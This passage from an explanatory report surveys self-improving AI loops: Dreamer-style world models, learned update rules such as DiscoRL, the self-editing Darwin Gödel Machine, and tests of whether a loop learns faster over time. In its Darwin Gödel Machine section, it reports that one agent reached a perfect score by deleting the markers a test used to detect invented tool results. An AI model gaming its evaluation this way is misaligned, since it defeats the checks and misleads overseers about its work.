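RL² and MAMBA learn a new task without updating their weights, unlike the agents that Burchi and colleagues kept training during an episode.

### Imagining new tasks to learn from

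Meta-learning needs many training tasks, and each needs its own data. *Dream to Adapt* (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaDreamer, which generates some of these tasks with a learned model. MetaDreamer builds on a meta-learning agent called PEARL rather than on Dreamer.

MetaDreamer's encoder summarises recent experience as a short list of numbers that identifies the task. Training encourages each number to represent one feature of the task, so a value halfway between those of two real tasks should describe a plausible task between them. A generative model predicts states and rewards from the list, and the policy trains on these predictions.

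The main test was merging onto a motorway. The car behind responds to the agent's acceleration in proportion to a hidden number $p$ between −1 and 1, so some drivers make room and others close the gap. If the real tasks include drivers with $p=0.2$ and $p=0.4$, MetaDreamer can simulate one with $p=0.3$.

With eight real tasks, adding eight imagined ones let MetaDreamer reach PEARL's level with about a hundredth of the real data. With 16 real tasks, it needed about a tenth, and its advantage in final performance was also smaller. Wen and colleagues also built knowledge of physics into the model, such as how speed changes position, so its predictions don't come entirely from data. The imagined tasks fill gaps between real ones, and the researchers leave going beyond the real tasks' range to future work.

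### Learning the update rule

The methods that store learning in memory don't change the outer update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper, describes a method that learns the whole update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. In Dreamer, people decided that the critic should predict returns, but this method can find a different prediction target.

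*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a much larger version from Google DeepMind. A neural network called the meta-network replaces the hand-written loss. It receives the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, and it outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights so that its outputs move closer to these targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the meta-network can use them in whatever way helps learning.

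DiscoRL trains with two loops:

- In the inner loop, many agents play in different environments. All of them use the same meta-network to update their weights.
- In the outer loop, the system measures how well the updated agents perform and works out how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their performance. It then changes the meta-network in the direction that helps.

A small example shows how the outer loop can do this. Suppose an agent has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and its return is $-(\theta-1)^2$, which is highest when $\theta=1$. The update rule is also a single number, $\eta$, which each update adds to $\theta$. If $\eta=0.2$, one update gives a weight of 0.2 and a return of −0.64. The slope of this return with respect to $\eta$ is $2(1-0.2)=1.6$. Because the slope is positive, a slightly larger $\eta$ would have given a higher return, so the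 outer loop raises $\eta$. DiscoRL's update rule is a whole network, and DiscoRL computes the same kind of slope for that network by working back through its agents' updates.

The meta-network starts out random, so its first updates teach the agents nothing useful. After discovery, people can freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch. The first finished rule, Disco57, was discovered by training agents on 57 Atari games. According to the team's 2025 paper in *Nature*, its interquartile mean on those games was 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. An interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it isn't comparable with DreamerV3's median of 830%.

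That test used new agents, but its games had also been used to discover the rule. Performance in other environments is better evidence that the rule is general. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 without changes to ProcGen's games and DMLab's three-dimensional tasks, and it did well on both. They then added these environments to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The rules also worked for larger agents than those used for discovery. Training on more numerous and varied environments produced better rules.

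Some of the predictions that emerged are about events moderately far ahead, such as large rewards or a change in how varied the policy's choices are. This fits the purpose of a critic, though no one specified these predictions.

Discovery takes far more experience than training one agent. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the method on a small scale, Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34.2 billion in total. Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours. *GREMLIN* used 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57, but its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images.

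All of this experience comes from the actual games. DiscoRL has no learned world model in which to try out update rules, and the method that improves the meta-network is fixed.

### Rewriting the code

A neural network can replace an update rule only where people have designed the system to allow it, but a program that edits its own source code could in principle change any part of itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-wrote the 2018 *World Models* paper, described the ideal case in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine contains a formal description of its hardware, environment and goal, along with a program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that making the change now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search.

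The proof requirement rules out harmful changes, as long as the formal description is correct. It also makes the machine impractical, because nobody knows how to prove, for example, that a different loss would make a robot arm learn to grasp faster. To find out, researchers train the arm with each loss and compare the results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, replaces the proof with a test. It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions:

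1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Show the agent records of its own failures and let it edit its own program.
3. Test the new version on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, among other changes.

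The team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It improved less, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at modifying agents. Self-editing is closer to an improving learning procedure than anything in the Dreamer cycle, but the language model's weights stayed fixed, and so did the rules for choosing parents and testing their descendants. Self-editing also brought a new form of reward exploitation. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from inventing tool results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect them.

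Later systems control more of the process themselves. Zong and colleagues list five things that people usually decide for a self-improving system: what changes, when, how, in which setting, and how to judge the result. Gödel Agent and HyperAgents can alter the procedures they use to modify themselves, and SIA chooses between changing its program and retraining its weights. Zong and colleagues' survey classifies most of these systems as early steps because a single agent changes while its tasks and evaluators stay the same. It places only RQGM beyond this stage. In RQGM, agents and evaluators change together, and another agent uses the results of both to guide the next changes.

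### AI systems that do AI research

The broadest loop of this kind is at AI companies, where models help build their successors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research.

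*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The learning procedure changes in this loop, because research can alter a model's losses, architecture and training data. People still choose which tasks to hand over and do much of the work the agents cannot. Both findings concern language models and the agents built on them, not Dreamer-type world models. Like people, the agents learn whether an idea works by running the experiment.

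### Predicting an experiment before running it

An agent that changes its own training program could use imagination when experiments take a lot of compute. A proposed change to the program is like an action, and the result of the training run is like the next observation. A model that predicts this result would let the agent compare many changes without doing a training run for each one.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured how well current language models predict the effects of program changes without special training. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight Kaggle competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Half of the requests to these models were for improvements, and half were for changes that would lower the score. Five models then received each program, its score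 and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

| Model | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Right direction | Slope of predicted against actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the highest prediction achieves a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain from choosing the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5. Accuracy depended heavily on the task, and Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation for classifying toxic comments but 39% for dog breeds.

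Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that the models underestimate large changes. But an agent choosing ideas has only the prediction and must estimate the result from it, so it needs the reverse comparison. Dividing $R^2$ by the slope gives the average actual gain per point of predicted gain, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3. The predictions are therefore too optimistic for the agent's purpose, and picking the highest of many will make this worse, as with the robot arm's estimates of its grasps.

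*TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, and also tests how well the systems predict an experiment's score. The simplest prediction is that the next experiment will score the same as the last one. Models have closed half the gap between that prediction's error and the smallest possible error. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

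Training on past experiments helps a great deal. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, built a world model for machine learning programs and cite the first Dreamer as a precedent. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on records of 497,056 runs, more than half of which had crashed or run out of time. The model takes a program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, and predicts any error, the program's printed output and the final score.

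| Correct predictions on 1,700 new programs | MLE-World | DeepSeek, a much larger model without this training | Copying the result of the most similar past program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Type of error, if any | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| Score, to within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

The programs were new but came from the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three tasks that MLE-World had not trained on, its accuracy at predicting printed output fell to 53.3%. It was weakest at predicting whether a program would run out of time, which is the kind of failure that wastes the most computing time.

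A research agent used the predictions to compare four candidate programs at each step. One of its five ways of choosing adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{value} = \text{predicted gain} + 0.5 \times (1 - \text{confidence})$$

A program with a predicted gain of 0.05 and a confidence of 95% has a value of 0.075, while one with a predicted gain of 0.02 and a confidence of 80% has a value of 0.12, so the search chooses the second. Like Plan2Explore, this search favours options whose outcomes the model predicts with less confidence.

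The agent runs the chosen program for real when the model's confidence is low, or when the program might be the best so far. This rule cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40%, depending on how the agent chose programs. In the best case, the agent used 5.7 hours of real runs in a 12-hour trial and placed at the 55th percentile of the competition leaderboards on average. Without the world model, it used 9.9 hours and placed at the 45th. The difference in placing varies a lot between tasks, so the time saved is the more reliable result. That saving doesn't count the half a million earlier runs, and relying on such runs makes sense mainly for a team that already has records of them. Ko and colleagues trained the model itself in 43 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

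### Training the researcher on imagined experiments

MLE-World helps an agent choose among ideas but doesn't make its ideas better. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a policy on the predictions, as Dreamer does. The policy is a language model, called the proposer, that suggests changes to the architecture, loss or optimiser of small language models.

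Reinforcement learning on real experiments would cost far too much. Training one model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200. Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 starting points per update and 8 proposals per starting point would need 25,600 such runs, or 1,152,000 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $16 million.

The system, LM2LM, replaces most of them with predictions:

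1. People run 100 experiments. A second language model, the research world model, receives the results as examples and predicts how much any new proposal would lower the loss.
2. The proposer suggests several changes for the same situation. Those with higher predicted gains than the group's average become more likely, with a bonus for variety and a penalty for repeating an earlier idea.
3. At intervals, the system runs some of the current proposer's most highly rated ideas for real and adds the results to the examples.

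The third step serves the same purpose as collecting new real episodes in the Dreamer cycle. The research world model's rankings of new proposals stayed largely accurate with this step, but without it they eventually became worse than random, because the proposer had moved towards ideas that the model overrated.

Lin and colleagues then tested the trained proposer's ideas on tasks it was not trained on. The gains below are reductions in loss, so higher is better. They are measured in different units for the two groups of models.

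| Proposer | Average gain, standard language models | Proposals that made things worse | Average gain, diffusion language models | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same model with 300 real results as examples | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6-sol with the same examples | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
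| LM2LM (Qwen3.8-27B after imagined experiments) | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

LM2LM had the highest average gains, and its experiments and predictions cost 33% less than collecting the 300 real results. More of its proposals did harm than GPT-6-sol's. On standard language models, it won only 51.7% of direct comparisons with GPT-6-sol, so its higher average must come from larger wins rather than more frequent ones. It also worked on a family of models absent from its training.

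Lin and colleagues' policy practises inside a learned model of experiments and gets better at changing how other networks learn. These networks are small language models that start from scratch each time. The policy's proposals don't apply to its own training, which still follows an update rule, a reward formula and a schedule of real experiments that the researchers wrote.

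## Testing whether a loop improves its own learning

Scores rise both with Dreamer, whose learning rules stay fixed, and with DiscoRL, which discovers a new update rule. Rising scores alone therefore don't show whether a loop is improving how it learns. Testing that requires measuring how much training the loop needs for a new task, and repeating the measurement as the loop continues.

### Measuring the cost of a new task

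The test needs tasks that the loop never practises. For a robot arm that practises with blocks, these could be putting a lid on a jar, hanging up a cup and opening a latch.

1. Before training starts, choose the held-out tasks and a score that counts as having learned them, such as success in 80% of attempts.
2. After each round of the loop, copy the whole system.
3. Let the copy learn each held-out task with whatever learning procedure it now has. Record the real steps and the computation it uses before it reaches the score.
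4. Delete the copy, so that nothing it learned from these tasks gets back into the loop.
5. Repeat with several random seeds, and report the runs that never reach the score.

Here are two invented loops:

| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A, score on the practised task | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Loop A, real steps to learn a new task | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
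| Loop B, real steps to learn a new task | 100,000 | 60,000 | 45,000 |

Loop A's policy improves every round, but its next task will take as long to learn as its first. Loop B learns faster each round, though its gains are shrinking. Round 2 takes 40,000 fewer steps than round 1, a 40% reduction, and round 3 takes 15,000 fewer than round 2, a 25% reduction. A steady 40% reduction would have brought round 3 down to 36,000 steps, and an accelerating improvement would have brought it lower.

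Counting computation can change the result. Suppose the procedure from round 2 uses twice as much computation per real step, perhaps because it imagines twice as many rollouts. If the original procedure uses one unit per step, a new task now takes 60,000 × 2 = 120,000 units, compared with 100,000 before. The loop needs less experience but more computation, so round 2 brings no gain for anyone whose main expense is computing. At the same doubled rate, round 3 takes 90,000 units, only 10% less than the original.

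Which count matters more depends on the price of a real step. If one costs as much as $r$ units of computation, the procedure from round 2 is cheaper overall when

$$60{,}000\,(r+2) < 100{,}000\,(r+1)$$

which holds when $r$ is above 0.5. On a physical robot it usually will be, but in a fast simulator it may not. Yang and colleagues say of RISE that it moves the main cost of robot learning from physical interaction to computation, so a study of such a system should report both.

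The steps the loop itself uses also count. If a round takes 2 million steps and saves 40,000 on every later task, it takes 50 tasks to save as many steps as the round used.

### Published studies that come close

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* credits Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s with the idea of judging a self-modification by its long-run benefits. It recommends tracking an agent's performance on held-out tasks from round to round, within a fixed budget.

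Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, did this for language-model agents that play chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. The model's weights stay frozen. Between rounds, the agent studies its training games and revises a store of programs, strategies and notes, which it can use in later games. After each round, the agent plays held-out games. Plasticity is the gain in score divided by the cost of learning:

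$$P = \frac{S(C^*) - S_0}{C^*}$$

Here $S_0$ is the initial score, and $C^*$ is the money spent on model calls by the time the agent has made 90% of its eventual improvement. $C^*$ includes money spent on revisions that the system rejected.

Averaged over the three board games, Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level but learned less efficiently than GPT-5.6 Sol, gaining 57 points per $1,000 compared with 298. The ranking also depended on the game. In NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds.

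Plasticity measures how quickly an agent improves at one game. The test above measures whether that speed changes, for example whether an agent that has already learned chess learns Go more cheaply. Singh and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so their results cannot show this. They also point out that they did not separate the effect of experience from that of extra computation. Doing so would require a comparison with an agent that spent the same money revising its notes without seeing any results.

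Robot researchers have run parts of this test separately. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey, describes ASPIRE, which builds up a library of skills. Its developers saved the library after different numbers of practice tasks, then tested each saved version, and an empty library, on unseen tasks. Developers of another system, ENPIRE, recorded the time and language-model tokens it needed to succeed. Measuring the time and tokens ENPIRE needs with each of ASPIRE's saved libraries would come very close to the full test.

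Experience from other tasks doesn't always help. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares AI research agents with and without experience from earlier tasks, on 19 new tasks. Experience raised more task scores than it lowered for five of the language models, but lowered more than it raised for Gemini and LongCat.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a rising score along with a strong claim about recursion. It describes a 27-billion-parameter language model that works in a text-based household and edits its own weights between shifts. The agent found that about a third of its practice steps ended without an action because its reasoning reached the length limit. It wrote a few lines of code to change one block of weights, compared the edited model with the original, and kept the change after it held up on 256 reserved tasks. Success on held-out tasks rose from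 41.6% to 45.2%.

Fan and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each session starts with the weights from the last one. But the agent kept only one edit in four sessions, which is too few to tell whether an edited agent finds its next improvement sooner. The paper's main results also concern how well the agent works, not how fast it learns.

### Resetting the weights

Loop B could learn a new task in 45,000 steps for two reasons. Its world model may already contain useful facts, such as how objects slide and how hard the gripper can squeeze. Or its learning procedure may have improved, so that it would learn faster even without those facts. Stored facts help only where they still apply, while a better procedure could also help in an environment the agent knows nothing about.

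To separate the two, reset the weights of the world model, policy and critic to random values. Keep the update rules, settings and any code the loop has changed, then run the test again. After round 3, the possible results include:

| Steps to learn a new task after the reset | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | The whole gain came from stored knowledge |
| 75,000 | The procedure saves 25,000 steps, and the other 30,000 depended on the old weights |
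| 45,000 | The whole gain came from a better procedure |

The reset should use several sets of random weights, since one lucky set could be mistaken for a better learning rule. A partial reset tests something different. Lu and colleagues kept a trained Pong model and started a new policy inside it, which measured how useful the model was as stored knowledge.

The check works for DiscoRL because the update rule has its own network, separate from the agents it trains, which lets researchers discard an agent and keep the rule. When Oh and colleagues use a finished rule to train new agents in unfamiliar environments, they keep only the rule, so their results are direct evidence of a better procedure.

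This test fails for RL² and MAMBA because the same recurrent weights store both facts about the training tasks and the method for exploring a new one. Resetting the weights of an agent trained on the closed drawers would erase its search method along with everything else, so it would need 100,000 steps again even though its procedure had improved.

For an agent of this kind, researchers can keep the weights, clear the memory, and make the new tasks less and less like the training tasks. An agent trained to search drawers could search shelves, then a building, then a set of web pages. The further the tasks can move from training before the agent loses its advantage, the more general its procedure must be, though this test never completely separates procedure from knowledge.

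Agents that rewrite their own programs need a different version of the check. Resetting the language model would destroy its ability to write code, so a fair comparison runs the old and new programs with the same unchanged model. If the model has edited its own weights, as in Fan and colleagues' study, comparing it with the unedited model measures the edit's effect but can't show whether the edit changed the model's knowledge or its procedure.

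### Applying the test to six systems

| System | What changed | What people fixed | What the developers measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | World model and policy | Rewards, settings and update rules | Scores on more than 150 tasks, each learned from scratch | Whether learning one task makes the next cheaper |
| Dreamer 4 | World model and policy, in a single round | Recordings, tasks, rewards and update rules | How often the agent obtained each Minecraft item | A second round, and the cost of a new task |
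| RISE | Policy, inside a world model trained beforehand | Task data, mix of real and imagined data, and update rule | Success on three real robot tasks | The cost of a fourth task, before and after practice |
| SIMA 2 | Policy and the tasks it practised | Scorer, task-setting model and training method | Scores over successive rounds and in unfamiliar scenes | The cost of learning another game after each round |
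| MAMBA | Weights of a network that learns new tasks in its memory | Outer training rule and family of tasks | Return over several episodes of a new task, and real steps in training | The cost of tasks outside the family |
| DiscoRL | Update rule | The method that improves the rule, and the training environments | Scores of new agents in unseen environments | Whether one discovered rule makes the next cheaper to find |

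DreamerV3 would behave like loop A because it starts from scratch on every task. Dreamer 4 and RISE could do better if a new task used objects their world models already predict well, but resetting their weights would remove that gain.

SIMA 2 is harder to judge because its developers came close to measuring the right quantity, learning speed, in people. They recruited players who had never seen *ASKA* or the Minecraft tasks, and *SIMA 2* reports that a person can learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The team therefore counted only first attempts when measuring how well a newcomer plays. The paper gives no matching figure for how quickly the agent learns a game, before or after self-improvement.

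MAMBA and DiscoRL have the best evidence of faster learning, but in both cases a fixed outer procedure produced the improvement. A stronger result would be an improved learning rule that reduces the resources needed to find the next one.

### Is Dreamer a precursor?

Embo, a robotics company that Hafner co-founded and now leads, makes the most direct case for Dreamer. Its launch statement of 23 November 2026 describes world models as "a training ground for self-improvement at scale" (Embo, 2026). Because demonstrations can't cover every object and situation a robot will meet, Embo plans to train one model on internet video, adapt it with experience from its own humanoid robots, and then improve it by reinforcement learning. Part of the reinforcement learning takes place in varied imagined scenes, which should prepare the robot for unfamiliar ones.

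*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) extends the argument beyond robots. Reinforcement learning already works well in games, mathematics and coding, where attempts are quick. In machine-learning engineering, a single action, such as training a model, can take days, and in science a result can take months to check. If slow attempts are what limits agents, a good world model removes that limit in all of these fields, including AI research itself.

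Embo's statement includes no results yet. It describes improvements in motor skills, which are part of the policy. The company could test its claim by training two copies of its model with the same real data and total computation, one with imagined practice and one without. If both did equally well in unfamiliar homes, imagined practice would not be the source of the improvement. If the robot kept needing the same number of real attempts to learn a new skill, however long it had practised, that would count against the larger claim that such practice leads to better learning.

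Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an agent needs data that improves as the agent does, and that it will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. They want agents to learn from one continuous stream of real interaction over months or years, with rewards that come from measured consequences. Such an agent can plan with a world model, provided that new experience keeps correcting the model. This approach is closer to Sutton's Dyna and the original Dreamer cycle than to Dreamer 4, which learns from fixed recordings.

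WoVR's simulated experiments support the idea that a loop benefits from collecting new data as its policy improves, since recordings of the improved policy helped more than the same number from the old one. RISE's success with a fixed model is weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be an agent that trained for many rounds on a fixed set of recordings and matched one that kept collecting data, with the same amount of computing.

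Silver and Sutton also expect physical experience to act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement, because a drug trial or a robot's movement can't be rushed. World models loosen this brake because imagined practice doesn't have to wait for real events, although the corrections that keep the model accurate still do.

Others expect self-improvement to come from systems that change the learning procedure itself, by discovering update rules or writing code. Zong and colleagues compared published results for agents that evolve together with other agents or with their environment, and found that the gains usually shrink towards a plateau. They suggest that letting the mechanism of improvement change as well might get past that plateau. DiscoRL is the best evidence for this approach. Lehman notes in *AI that develops its own algorithms* (2025) that DiscoRL's rule got better with more training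 environments, which suggests that adding environments could improve it further.

On this view, Dreamer improves its world model and policy but not its learning algorithm, which matters most. The view would be weaker if discovered learning rules lost their advantage in environments unlike the ones they were discovered in, or if the tenth useful change to an agent's code took as much effort to find as the first. Fan and colleagues' experiment can't settle the second point, because it produced only one kept edit in four sessions.

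Some developers of world models do not present them as a route to recursive self-improvement. Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it* (2026) reports a talk by Jeff Hawke, co-founder of the world-model company Odyssey, who distinguished the bet that AI can bootstrap its own intelligence from Odyssey's bet that it can "learn from the world directly". The two can be combined, as in LM2LM, where practice on imagined experiments leads to changes in how other models learn. Dreamer's method could therefore plausibly play a supporting part in a self-improving system.

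### What people can inspect

When a loop practises in a world model, people can watch the model's predictions. They can decode Dreamer's rollouts into images, take the controls in Dreamer 4's model, or play RISE's predictions beside footage of the real robot. Watching them exposes errors such as a box that jumps into the gripper.

A model can generate realistic video and still predict the effects of actions poorly. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of adapting RISE's dynamics model. In one, each training batch came from only a few tasks, so the model saw many different actions in similar scenes. This made the video slightly less realistic (Fréchet video distance rose from 61 to 67), but the error in predicted motion fell from 0.68 to 0.54, and the policy's success at sorting bricks rose from 40% to 70%. Someone who chose the model with the more natural-looking clips might have picked the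 worse one for training.

Images also leave out the predicted rewards and values that guide the policy. Rimon and colleagues found a fault in VariBAD, the agent they compared with MAMBA, by plotting the reward it predicted for each square of a small map. VariBAD predicted rewards right next to it, so it stayed where it was. A video of the rooms alone would have shown the agent standing still, but not the predictions that kept it there.

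None of these views shows whether the learning procedure has improved, because the same rollouts could train a fast learner or a slow one. DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so people have to infer what it does from its predictions and from the agents it trains. Silver and Sutton warn that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret.

Code is easier to read. In Singh and colleagues' study, one Claude Fable 5 agent wrote its own chess engine and revised it after particular mistakes. For example, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions after throwing away winning games. Fan and colleagues' agent wrote its weight edit in three lines, and people can undo it exactly. But reading a change doesn't show whether the agent will use it or whether it will help. One GPT-5.5 agent used its saved chess tools for nearly every relevant move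 in rounds 2 to 8, but for half or fewer from round 9 on, even though the tools hadn't changed.
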